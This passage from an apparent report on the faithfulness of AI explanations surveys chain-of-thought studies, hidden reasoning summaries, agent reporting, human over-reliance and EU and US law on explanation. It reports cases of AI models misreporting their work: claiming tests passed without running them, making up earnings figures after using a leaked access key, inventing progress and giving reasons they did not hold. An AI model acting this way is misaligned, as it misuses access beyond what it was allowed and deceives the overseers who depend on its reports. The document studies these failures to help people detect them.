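Even an explanation that misdescribes the computation can help people predict the model's behaviour. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. A model might judge that a patient has heart disease and explain why. Another language model, the predictor, then had to guess what the first model would decide about a similar patient, who differed in at most two features. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

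gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Across 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, every model's explanations helped predictors anticipate its answers, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in accuracy. Chains of thought also helped when predictors read them instead of explanations written for users. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks.

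That directly challenges *From Plausible to Actionable*, which argues that language models have no access to the processes behind their outputs, so their explanations are unlikely to be genuine introspection. The addition case fits that view. But a model might have no record of how its layers compute an answer and still have information about which features of a patient affect its decisions. Mayne and colleagues' evidence supports only self-knowledge about which features matter.

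The addition case also shows that their measure can't detect when an explanation predicts the model's answers but is wrong about the mechanism. Someone who believed that Claude carries the one would predict its answers to other sums very well, because both methods give the right total, so the explanation would score highly. This may not matter to a patient or a loan applicant, who mainly needs to know what the model would decide if her circumstances changed, but it matters a great deal to an engineer who wants to repair the model.

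Some explanations made prediction worse. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% were "highly misleading", Mayne and colleagues' term for explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one driving dilemma, going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 went straight on and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men, although its explanation implied that it would go straight on again.

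In predictions of income, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education. Differences in sex, race or age had no such effect. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had difficulty describing how they used the most relevant facts, rather than concealing a bias. But the driving dilemma shows that an explanation can still hide a bias.

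The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues want people to keep using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, with checks, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. The prediction tests show that the text is informative on average, but the hint tests show that a factor can decide the answer without appearing in the text. A factor's absence from a chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that it played no part.

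### Choosing a test for the claim

Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans, and the chain of thought for one applicant discusses only her employment. If the bank wants to tell her that her postcode played no part, it should change the postcode in her application, leave everything else the same and run the model several times. To make the claim about all its applicants, it should do this for a large random sample of them. If decisions change and the chains of thought never mention postcodes, the bank has found the same failure as in the hint test, but with a factor that matters to real people. This test is also more realistic than planting hints, because loan applications rarely include someone's opinion about the right answer.

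If the bank claims that the written reasoning produces the decisions, it needs to remove or replace that reasoning and measure how often the decision changes. If it claims that the reasoning helps applicants see what would change the outcome, it needs to run a prediction test on pairs of similar applicants, and should report how often the explanation led predictors to the wrong answer.

For any hint test, the developer should publish the number of switches, an estimate of how many happened by chance, the judge's full instructions and separate results for each type of hint. With 160 switches caused by the hint, a rate of 31% is accurate only to within about seven percentage points, before allowing for errors by the judge. Young recommends using at least two judges and reporting the range between them. Sonnet 4 judged all 10,276 cases for $48.99, so cost is no obstacle. People should also label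 a random sample, because two automatic judges can make the same mistake.

A developer that has no test it trusts can disclose that. Mayne and colleagues point out that Anthropic did so, stating in its published documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of the model's reasoning.

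## Judging summaries of a model's reasoning and actions

Testing a chain of thought requires its full text, which most users of commercial models never see. They see the final answer and perhaps a reasoning summary, a shortened version that the company shows instead. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by reading files and running commands, they usually see its final report but not the log of what it did.

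A model's chain of thought, the summary of it, and the final answer can each leave out information. Suppose a bank's language model rejects a loan applicant partly because of her postcode. The postcode may affect the computation without appearing in the chain of thought. If it does appear, in one sentence out of two hundred, the summary may list only her finances and local conditions as factors. The final answer, a draft letter, may list only her debts. A loan officer who reads the summary and the letter will find them consistent and won't learn about the postcode from either.

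A model's chain of thought leaves out some of its computation, and the amount left out may be growing. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI evaluated its Astra model and found a substantial decline in how much the chain of thought can reveal about potential misbehaviour.

### What the companies show

According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can request a summary, but newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. A different model writes the summary, and the model that does the reasoning never receives it, so the summary can't have influenced the answer. It is a post-hoc explanation of a chain of thought that may itself be incomplete.

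Some Claude models also write short progress notes between steps for the person watching. These notes also reach the user as summaries, which look the same as summaries of the reasoning when a developer turns those on.

OpenAI also withholds the raw text on the models it hosts. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5 and similar models, developers get a summary only if they ask for one, and they may first have to verify their organisation. A "summarizer" writes the summary, and its settings depend on the model. In OpenAI's example, someone asks for the capital of France, and the summary includes a remark that it might be nice to hint at the city's charm. A reader can't tell whether the model wrote that or the summarizer added it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight models, which anyone can download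 and run, return the raw text.

Google offers "thought summaries", which it describes as summarized versions of the model's raw thoughts. Developers can inspect the entire thinking process in the Agent Studio tool, according to Google Cloud's *思考モード* ("Thinking mode").

The companies promise little about accuracy. Anthropic says its summaries preserve the "key ideas" but gives no error rate. OpenAI makes no claim about accuracy in its guide, and Google says its summaries "offer insights" into the reasoning. Even a summarizer that reliably kept the key ideas might treat a sentence about a postcode as minor.

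### Why they withhold the full text

Anthropic gives "preventing misuse" as its reason for not showing a model's full reasoning, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "safety". Neither company explains the danger there. Copying is probably one concern, since a competitor could train its own model on the full reasoning. Newer Claude models may refuse to write out their reasoning in the answer, and Anthropic labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction". The raw reasoning might also contain dangerous details that the model left out of its answer.

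A better argument for hiding the chain of thought from customers is that if they read and rated it, the company would be tempted to train the model to make it presentable, and the chain of thought might then reveal less. This argument doesn't apply to an auditor whose opinion is never used in training.

Outsiders who have only a summary of a model's chain of thought can't examine the chain of thought itself, and OpenAI has made the case for giving them access. In its research on scheming, where a model secretly pursues aims of its own, OpenAI reported that its results relied on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning, and it urged developers to keep that reasoning transparent. Constantin (2026) reports in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that the company also wrote that decisions about AI development need evidence outsiders can examine for themselves.

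A company could at least publish how much its summaries leave out. It could run the hint test, collect the chains of thought that mention the hint, and count how many of their summaries still do. If 200 chains of thought mentioned the hint but only 150 of their summaries did, the summarizer would have left it out a quarter of the time. Outsiders can't do this for a hosted model because they don't have the original chains of thought.

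### What final answers leave out

With open-weight models, researchers can compare the whole chain of thought with the answer. Young (2026) did this in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, using the same 12 models and 498 questions as *Lie to Me*. The comparison covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer the hint pointed to. Young searched the chain of thought and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

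| Where the hint's words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought and answer | 32.4% |
| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The share of cases in which the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In 819 cases, GPT-OSS-120B never mentioned the hint in its answer.

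The 55.4% doesn't measure how often explanations were false. For the models with the highest rates, most of these answers were a single letter, such as "C", which gives no reason and so can't give a false one. The word search is also crude. It misses paraphrases, and listed words such as "source" and "pattern" can easily appear by chance in thousands of words of reasoning.

An answer is worse when it gives a reason that the model didn't have. On a question about diabetes and urinary catheters, DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its chain of thought that high blood sugar promotes bacterial growth, which supported option B. It then chose D, as the hint suggested, and wrote in its answer that diabetes dilutes the urine, leaving fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. That argument did not appear in its chain of thought. In another case, GPT-OSS-120B wrote in its reasoning that it would not state that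 D was false, "to avoid confusion". Young read only about 60 cases this closely, too few to tell how common such answers are. The study included no closed models, such as Claude or GPT-5.

### What agents' reports leave out

An agent's report is easier to check than a chain of thought because readers can compare it with a log. The software that runs the agent, not the agent itself, logs every tool call, such as a file edit, a search or a command.

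*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects, with 355,942 tool calls in total. On average, the closing report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The researchers also gave each report to a language model and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the lists scored 0.20 on average against the real logs.

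These figures mostly reflect how short the reports are. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. If each claim covers one action, a report of that length can mention only about 7% of the actions. Readers don't need every action listed, since many are as minor as opening a file. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is weak evidence that the work went badly.

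It matters more whether a supervisor can learn what she needs from the report. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, tested this on 37 coding tasks with 4,799 questions about matters such as failures, progress and remaining risks. A language model answered the questions from different parts of the record:

| What the reader had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
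| Everything shown in the terminal window | 73.6% |
| The full record | 92.7% |

Some of the questions concerned details that no supervisor would need, but the gap between the reports and the full record was still 36 percentage points on a sample of questions that two language models both judged relevant to supervision. In one case, the reports didn't convey something the agent had noticed: on some websites, a user who changed her password might get a server error on her other devices instead of being logged out.

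When Xu and colleagues questioned the agents directly, 93.6% of the answers were correct, so the agents could supply the missing information. But a supervisor who has never heard of a problem won't ask about it. Briefly mentioning a problem doesn't help much either. When a report had mentioned something without enough detail, mentioning it again had no detectable effect on the reader's answers, but adding the evidence raised the score by 19 points compared with the mention alone.

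### Reports that follow the abandoned plan

Coding agents often state a plan before they start, and on average they abandoned 28% of the planned steps in the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied. The researchers sorted the steps in each plan, log and report into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

drift = (share of the report's steps found in the plan) − (share of the report's steps found in the log)

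where the steps must appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs them. If its report lists all three steps, the plan contains 3/3 of them and the log 2/3, so the drift is 1/3. A positive number means that the report is closer to the plan than to what happened.

Across 2,327 sessions, the median drift was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). Reports were typically closer to the log when agents had carried out every planned step in order, and closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it. The measure has only six types of step, so it can't distinguish editing the planned file from editing a different one. It also doesn't show why drift occurs.

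The study shows that the reports are thin, but it doesn't establish how often they are false. A language model helped judge whether the log supported each claim, and these judgements classed 35.3% of claims as unsupported. But when the researchers checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%, not much better than chance. The model had accepted 67% of these claims as supported, while the researchers accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusion from the 35.3%.

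Some of the claims checked by hand lacked support. One report read "All tests pass", but the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another said the agent had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push command.

The six incident reports that accompanied OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 include a more serious case. An internal model had to answer questions about company earnings. As Constantin describes, it searched public code for leaked access keys, found one and used it. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. A reader who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it. All six incidents involved unreleased models or training runs, so they don't show how often released products do this. But OpenAI has also found that ChatGPT promised users it would work in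 the background, which it couldn't do, and then invented progress.

### What developers can do

A developer should label every summary as a summary and state who or what wrote it. For example, the label could be "A second model wrote this summary of the reasoning. It may leave out factors that affected the answer." If the summary field is empty because the company hides the reasoning, the developer should explain that in the label, or users may think the model did no reasoning.

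Each claim in an agent's report should link to the log that the software keeps, because an agent can manufacture other evidence. In another of OpenAI's incidents, models uploaded data to file-sharing sites so they could cite it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that claims about actions and claims about outcomes need different links. "I edited the login file" can link to the edit, but "the bug is fixed" has to link to the test that confirmed it, and the software can flag the claim if there was no such test.

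The software, not the agent, should list the failed and skipped steps. It can search the records directly for commands that returned errors and planned steps with no matching action. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that each entry needs enough evidence to answer the obvious questions, such as what the error was and whether the agent fixed it or worked around it.

The agent should also report what it did not read or run. A useful report might be: "I changed two login files. I ran 40 login tests, of which 38 passed and 2 failed (log, step 51). I did not run the payment tests. I read only the first 200 of the 900 lines in the settings file." This is longer than "Fixed the login bug and all tests pass", but the supervisor knows where to look next.

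The software should check the report against the finished work, since agents often start writing before they are done. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), about 23.5% of agents changed their final analysis after starting the report. Any figure written before the change may be out of date. The researchers could see only a summary of the agents' reasoning, but they found these changes in the record of tool calls.

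Finally, the developer should give supervisors the log itself. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, already does this for agents that work on its public projects. *AgentLogs* (2026) collected 635,886 sessions from GitHub, each including the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call and its result. Logs from private projects may contain passwords or customers' data, so a developer may have to remove some entries first, and should mark where it removed them.

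## Testing what readers conclude from an explanation

A developer can check that an explanation is faithful without showing it to anyone, but readers may still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people. The researchers explained two simple kinds of model that people can read directly, so they knew their explanations were faithful. For each explanation, participants judged two statements about the model, one that the explanation settled and one that it gave no information about.

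Suppose a bank tells a refused applicant that she would have got the loan with $14,000 in her account. She can correctly conclude that this change would have reversed the decision, but not that savings affect the model's decisions more than any other feature, because the explanation doesn't rank the features.

Xuan and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation. Participants found it easier to recognise what they could conclude from each kind than what they couldn't. They understood feature importance scores and plots of the model's decision boundary best, but they also read too much into these most often. People who read too much into an explanation were more confident than those who noticed its limits. Developers therefore need to test what readers conclude from even clear explanations.

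### Why satisfaction and trust are the wrong measures

The easiest test is a questionnaire that asks readers whether they understood the explanation, liked it and trusted the model. A misleading explanation can score well on all three. *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) describes a study in which 32 people read short or detailed explanations of the data used to train AI systems. The detailed versions got higher ratings for trust, fairness and understanding, and people preferred them even though they took more effort. Anik and Bunt warn that these readers may only have felt they understood more. The researchers also asked participants to list each system's strengths and weaknesses, but the answers were hard to score because people drew different, defensible conclusions from the same information.

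Trust can also change while behaviour stays the same. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links the claims in a language model's answers to evidence in research papers. The 26 participants reported trusting the model less than when they used an ordinary interface, but they didn't rely on it significantly less. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that people may trust a system because it agrees with them, or rely on one they distrust because they have no choice.

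Technical training doesn't remove the problem. In 2020, researchers gave 11 data scientists a dataset and a model with six common faults, along with SHAP or a similar explanation tool. On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the faults but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One fault made it look as if being exactly 38 years old greatly raised a person's chance of a high income. One participant noticed this, couldn't think of a reason, and accepted it because the chart showed it.

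The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed some of them charts that presented the least important features as the most important. This group found the explanations about as reasonable as others found the genuine ones, but had less confidence in the model, even though the fault was in the charts.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A better test measures how often people follow a model's output when it is wrong (over-reliance) and reject it when it is right (under-reliance). The developer shows participants a mixture of right and wrong outputs, and adds the explanation for a randomly chosen half of the participants.

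In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from the language model GPT-5.1. Three car experts had decided the right answers, and the advice was right for 75% of the cars. The study split participants into four groups of 60. One group saw only the model's overall verdict, and another saw the same verdict with a short written explanation.

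| | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 71.9% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 40.0% |
| Made the right decision | 61.8% | 63.9% |

A developer who looked only at the last row might conclude that the explanation helped people judge the advice. But the group with the explanation simply agreed with the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The last row combines the other two:

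right decisions = (share of advice that is right × rate of following it) + (share that is wrong × rate of rejecting it)

The model was right 75% of the time, so agreeing with it more often led to more correct decisions. If it had been right only half the time and people had behaved in the same way, both groups would have made the right decision about 56% of the time. Both groups also did worse than the 75% they would have reached by always following the model's advice.

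The other two groups also saw two separate verdicts, one based on the car's photographs and the other on its technical details. People followed the advice more when they could see that these verdicts agreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. The agreement therefore made the advice more persuasive, although it was not evidence that the advice was right.

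In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) report that explanations improved decisions in earlier studies, but that the AI alone did better in those studies than the people using it. Anything that made people agree with the AI more would therefore have raised their scores. They chose cases where the AI was about as accurate as people, and tested 1,626 participants on judging reviews and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. People working with the AI did better than either alone. Adding explanations did not improve results significantly more than showing the AI's confidence, because explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

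Agreement can also be a coincidence, since someone may have reached the same answer without the advice. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore decided first, saw the advice and could then change their minds. This allows two more precise measures:

- among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, how often they switched to the right answer;
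- among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, how often they kept their answer.

### True information that wins unearned trust

An explanation can increase over-reliance on a model even if everything in it is true. "Trust junk" means charts and figures that raise people's trust in a model without giving them useful information about how it works. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested its effect in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that predicts who will pass the bar exam, which American lawyers must take. The model predicted that every Black male candidate would fail and everyone else would pass.

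On records of about 20,000 candidates from the 1990s, this model was right 93.7% of the time. A model that predicted that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time. The discriminatory rule made the predictions less accurate because most of the Black men had passed too.

The researchers divided 83 participants into three groups of 27 or 28. Each person looked at eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. The displays varied in how much they contained:

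- The smallest display gave the candidate's profile, the model's prediction, and the name of the prestigious university whose computer scientists had supposedly built the model.
- The middle display added statistics about the model's accuracy.
- The fullest display also had charts of the candidate's scores, and profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results.

The added figures were all correct, but none helped people judge whether the model was fair. Charts of grades and test scores suggested that the model used them, when it used only race and gender. Showing the similar candidates' real results instead of the model's predictions also helped hide this rule.

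| | Fullest display | Other two groups combined |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% |
| Share of participants' errors that came from following the model | 89.3% | 75.3% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (score) | 34.2 | 26.4 |

Someone who rarely overrules a model will rarely overrule it wrongly, so a larger share of their mistakes will come from following it. The second row therefore doesn't show that people with the fullest display made more mistakes. The result for agreement is easier to interpret. People with the fullest display also trusted the model more than those with the smallest, with average trust scores of 25.3 and 16.8.

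In written comments, 12 of the 28 people with the smallest display mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was doing. Lakkaraju and Bastani had misled law students with rules that left out race and gender, but people in this study were misled without being shown a false rule.

The groups were small, and the results on fairness were weaker than those on agreement. Answers to the four fairness questions differed significantly on race, but not on gender bias, overall bias or ethics. People with the smallest display rated the model's fairness across races at 3.9 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. Each larger display also added a different kind of information, so the study can't show whether people responded to the amount of information or to a particular kind, such as the similar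 candidates.

### Explanations that argue for something false

Explanations can also make a wrong output more harmful. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment that tested this with 589 people. Participants rated statements, including news headlines, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), then saw feedback from an AI system and could change their ratings. Some saw only a label of "true" or "false", and others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early language model.

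| Effect of wrong feedback | Belief in false headlines | Belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The label alone caused most of the harm, but adding an explanation increased that harm by more than 40%. People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not significantly less affected. Explanations that didn't logically support their conclusions were less convincing.

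Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest this may be because deceptive explanations are more novel or emotional. People may also have already believed many of the true headlines, which left honest explanations little room to raise their ratings. The researchers had not planned this comparison. They also generated several explanations for each headline and selected among them, so the results show more about what a deliberate deceiver could achieve than about the effect of a model's ordinary mistakes.

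A misleading explanation can do harm even when the answer is correct. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 22 master's students in AI 19 logic puzzles, along with answers from a simulated version of ChatGPT. Of the 13 correct answers, seven came with sound explanations and six with misleading ones. In one puzzle, students had to find the odd word out. The correct answer was "flowers", because the other words were names of flowers. The system chose "flowers" but explained that the other words were names of colours.

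The students did significantly worse on puzzles where a correct answer came with a misleading explanation, and the effect was largest among weaker students. Their confidence didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of puzzle. Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", because people's opinion of the explanation affects their opinion of the advice. However, the sound and misleading explanations came with different puzzles, so some of the gap may be due to difficulty. With only 22 students, the study could also have missed a real difference in confidence. A test with only wrong outputs would miss this kind of harm, so tests also have to measure under-reliance.

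### Which format helps people find mistakes

The same reasoning can be laid out in different ways, and readers' favourite may not be the one that helps them most. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats. They kept only problems that it solved correctly in all six, then planted a single error in some of the written solutions. Fifty people looked for errors and later chose their favourite format. These were the three most popular:

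| Format | Favourite of | False alarms in sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |

People most often chose the series of smaller questions as the best format for critical evaluation, but it produced the most false alarms.

The false-alarm rates come from very few judgements, because each person checked only one solution in each format and some of those contained errors. Rates of 19.2% and 7.7% would correspond to five and two false alarms among 26 people, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference in locating errors, 57.1% against 95.5%, is much less likely to be chance, even with only about 20 judgements per format. The formats also differed in length and wording, so it isn't clear that structure caused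 the difference. The study is a good reason to test formats, but it doesn't prove that plain steps are always best.

The kind of error also matters. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to each read one example of a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour in a scene was morally acceptable, and say whether the reasoning contained an error.

| Fault in the reasoning | Readers who reported an error |
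|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| A missing step | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers detected 39.4% of the omissions. This figure overstates how well they did, because 15.5% of readers reported an error when there was none. Omissions were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in the ordinary reasoning of six models. Readers' trust in the model correlated strongly with whether they agreed with its verdict (0.82). A confident tone made readers less likely to report errors but didn't change their trust, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the tone's effect on error reporting.

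### When explanations help

Explanations don't always increase over-reliance. In the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, saliency maps helped radiologists, possibly because the radiologists could look at the marked part of the scan and judge it for themselves. A loan officer who reads that debt contributed −0.22 to a score has nothing comparable to look at.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations can stop people from accepting wrong suggestions, but only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. *Is That Clear?* (2026) describes experiments by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased people's reliance on a language model, while links to sources, which can make checking easier, helped them reject wrong answers. Both explanations and links also made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

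Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer, for example by having them decide for themselves first. Raees and Papangelis report that this improved reliance, as did second opinions. In the experiments they reviewed, explanations based on features or similar examples generally had no effect on appropriate reliance, and neither did displaying the AI's uncertainty. But 20 of the 22 experiments used people without expertise in the task, so the results may not apply to professionals. Users also tend to prefer methods that require less thought, which is another reason not to choose an explanation by its satisfaction score.

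Under-reliance can be as hard to correct as over-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which some people kept rejecting predictions from models much more accurate than themselves, even when the models gave explanations. A developer who tries only to make readers more sceptical could make under-reliance worse.

### A test that a small team can run

The right test depends on what the reader has to do. A loan officer decides whether to follow the model, so the team can measure over-reliance and under-reliance. A refused applicant has no advice to accept or reject, so the team needs to find out what she believes and what she plans to do next.

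1. Write down what readers should conclude, and which false conclusions would harm them. For the letter about savings, one false conclusion is that savings matter most to the model. Another is that the advice will still hold in two years.
2. Show the explanation to ten people like its intended readers and ask each of them what they would do next. If one reader in five misunderstands it in a certain way, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will do so. Rewrite the explanation and try it on ten new people.
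3. Turn the conclusions into statements that a larger group can mark as "true", "false" or "the explanation doesn't tell me". Ask how confident they are in each answer. Anik and Bunt recommend questions about an explanation's limits, because people can answer questions about its content by copying from it.
4. If readers will act on the model's outputs, run the reliance experiment. Give each person eight right and eight wrong outputs, drawn at random from real cases whose correct answers are known. Let them decide first, then show everyone the output and a random half the explanation as well, and let them revise their answers.
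5. Before collecting any data, decide how large an increase in over-reliance or under-reliance would be unacceptable.

Real models are usually wrong less than half the time, but a test with only one or two wrong outputs per person would provide little evidence about over-reliance. The team can calculate the rates for right and wrong outputs separately, then use the model's real accuracy to estimate how many correct decisions people would make in practice. Participants who notice many errors may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the estimate may be too high.

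The number of participants determines how small an effect the team can find. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two equal groups, the difference has to be about

2.8 × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of people in each group and s is the standard deviation of their individual rates. If s is 20 percentage points, 60 people per group can reveal a difference in over-reliance of about 10 points, and 20 people per group a difference of about 18. The explanations in the car study changed the rate of rejecting wrong advice by only about four points. A small team that finds no significant difference therefore can't announce that its explanation is harmless, and should publish the range of effects that its data allow.

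The team also needs a wide range of cases, because people's success in the car study depended far more on which car they were judging than on who they were. Mishra and colleagues drew each person's 16 cars from a pool of 64, which is safer than showing everyone the same few. They paid participants £2.50 each for a session that typically took 17 minutes. At that rate, 120 people would cost £300 before the recruitment site's fees, though professionals would cost much more.

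The team can use the same experiment to compare formats or test whether a warning changes what people do. If the explanation raises over-reliance beyond the limit set in advance, the team should change it or show the output without it, then test the new version on new people.

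## Finding out what the law requires developers to explain

A developer's legal duty to explain depends on its role. A company that sells a credit-scoring system may have to give information to the banks that buy it, while a bank that refuses a loan must give the applicant reasons. Most of the main rules in the European Union and the United States require the explanation to be true, but none of them prescribes a test for faithfulness.

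| Rule | Who owes it | To whom | Must it be true? | Must it be understandable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Supplier of a high-risk system | Organisations that use it | Yes, "correct" and "complete" | Yes, "clear" and "comprehensible" |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation that uses the system | Person affected by a decision | Probably, but no word requires it | Yes, "clear" |
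| EU data protection law | Organisation behind an automated decision | Person it concerns | Yes, the procedure "actually applied" | Yes, concise and intelligible |
| US credit law | Lender | Refused applicant | Yes | Partly, since reasons must be specific |
| US law on deception | Most businesses | Consumers | It must not mislead | No separate duty |

### What suppliers must tell the organisations that use their systems

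The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes providers, who put a system on the market, from deployers, who use it in their work. It bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's credit or screen job applicants.

Providers of these systems must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13*, the European Commission's online copy of the current wording. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and what risks it could pose to people's rights. Where relevant, they must also cover its performance on particular groups, what it can provide to explain its outputs, and how deployers should interpret those outputs.

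It makes more sense to read "concise" and "complete" as requiring a short account of everything deployers need to know, including the limits, than as describing the model itself. The two words would conflict in a description of the model, since Rao proved that any explanation simpler than a model is wrong somewhere. If a system comes with SHAP values and the top feature often changes from run to run, instructions that omit this are incomplete.

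The Act doesn't set a minimum fidelity or any similar figure. European standards bodies are working on the details, and Günther and colleagues explain that providers who follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply. They also suggest using explanation cards to meet Article 13's requirements.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, employment and education, as the National Law Review notes. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the duties because standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

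Systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in 2027 and still be using it in 2029 without ever having received Article 13 instructions. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The amended Act will also require the provider of a general-purpose system to disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes to any company that turns it into a high-risk one. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

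### What an affected person can ask for

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people such as refused loan applicants can ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on them, and they must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

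Unlike Article 13, Article 86 doesn't include the word "correct". An explanation that lists the wrong factors doesn't give the main elements of the decision, so Article 86 probably implies a duty to be truthful, but an applicant might have to argue this in court.

It is also unclear when the right begins. Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), a consumer manual on an Austrian ministry's website, gives 2 August 2026 as the start date. The 2026 amendment postponed only parts of an earlier chapter, so read literally, Article 86 already applies. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market may also cover deployers. A bank could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet require it to explain its decisions.

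Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), interprets this to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply wherever data protection law entitles someone to an explanation. The research group AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical effect for this reason. It could matter most when a person makes the final decision with a system's help, because the data protection right covers fully automated decisions.

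### The refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included an explanation of an individual decision. One reason, according to *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024), is that the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in the GDPR's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but don't create rights.

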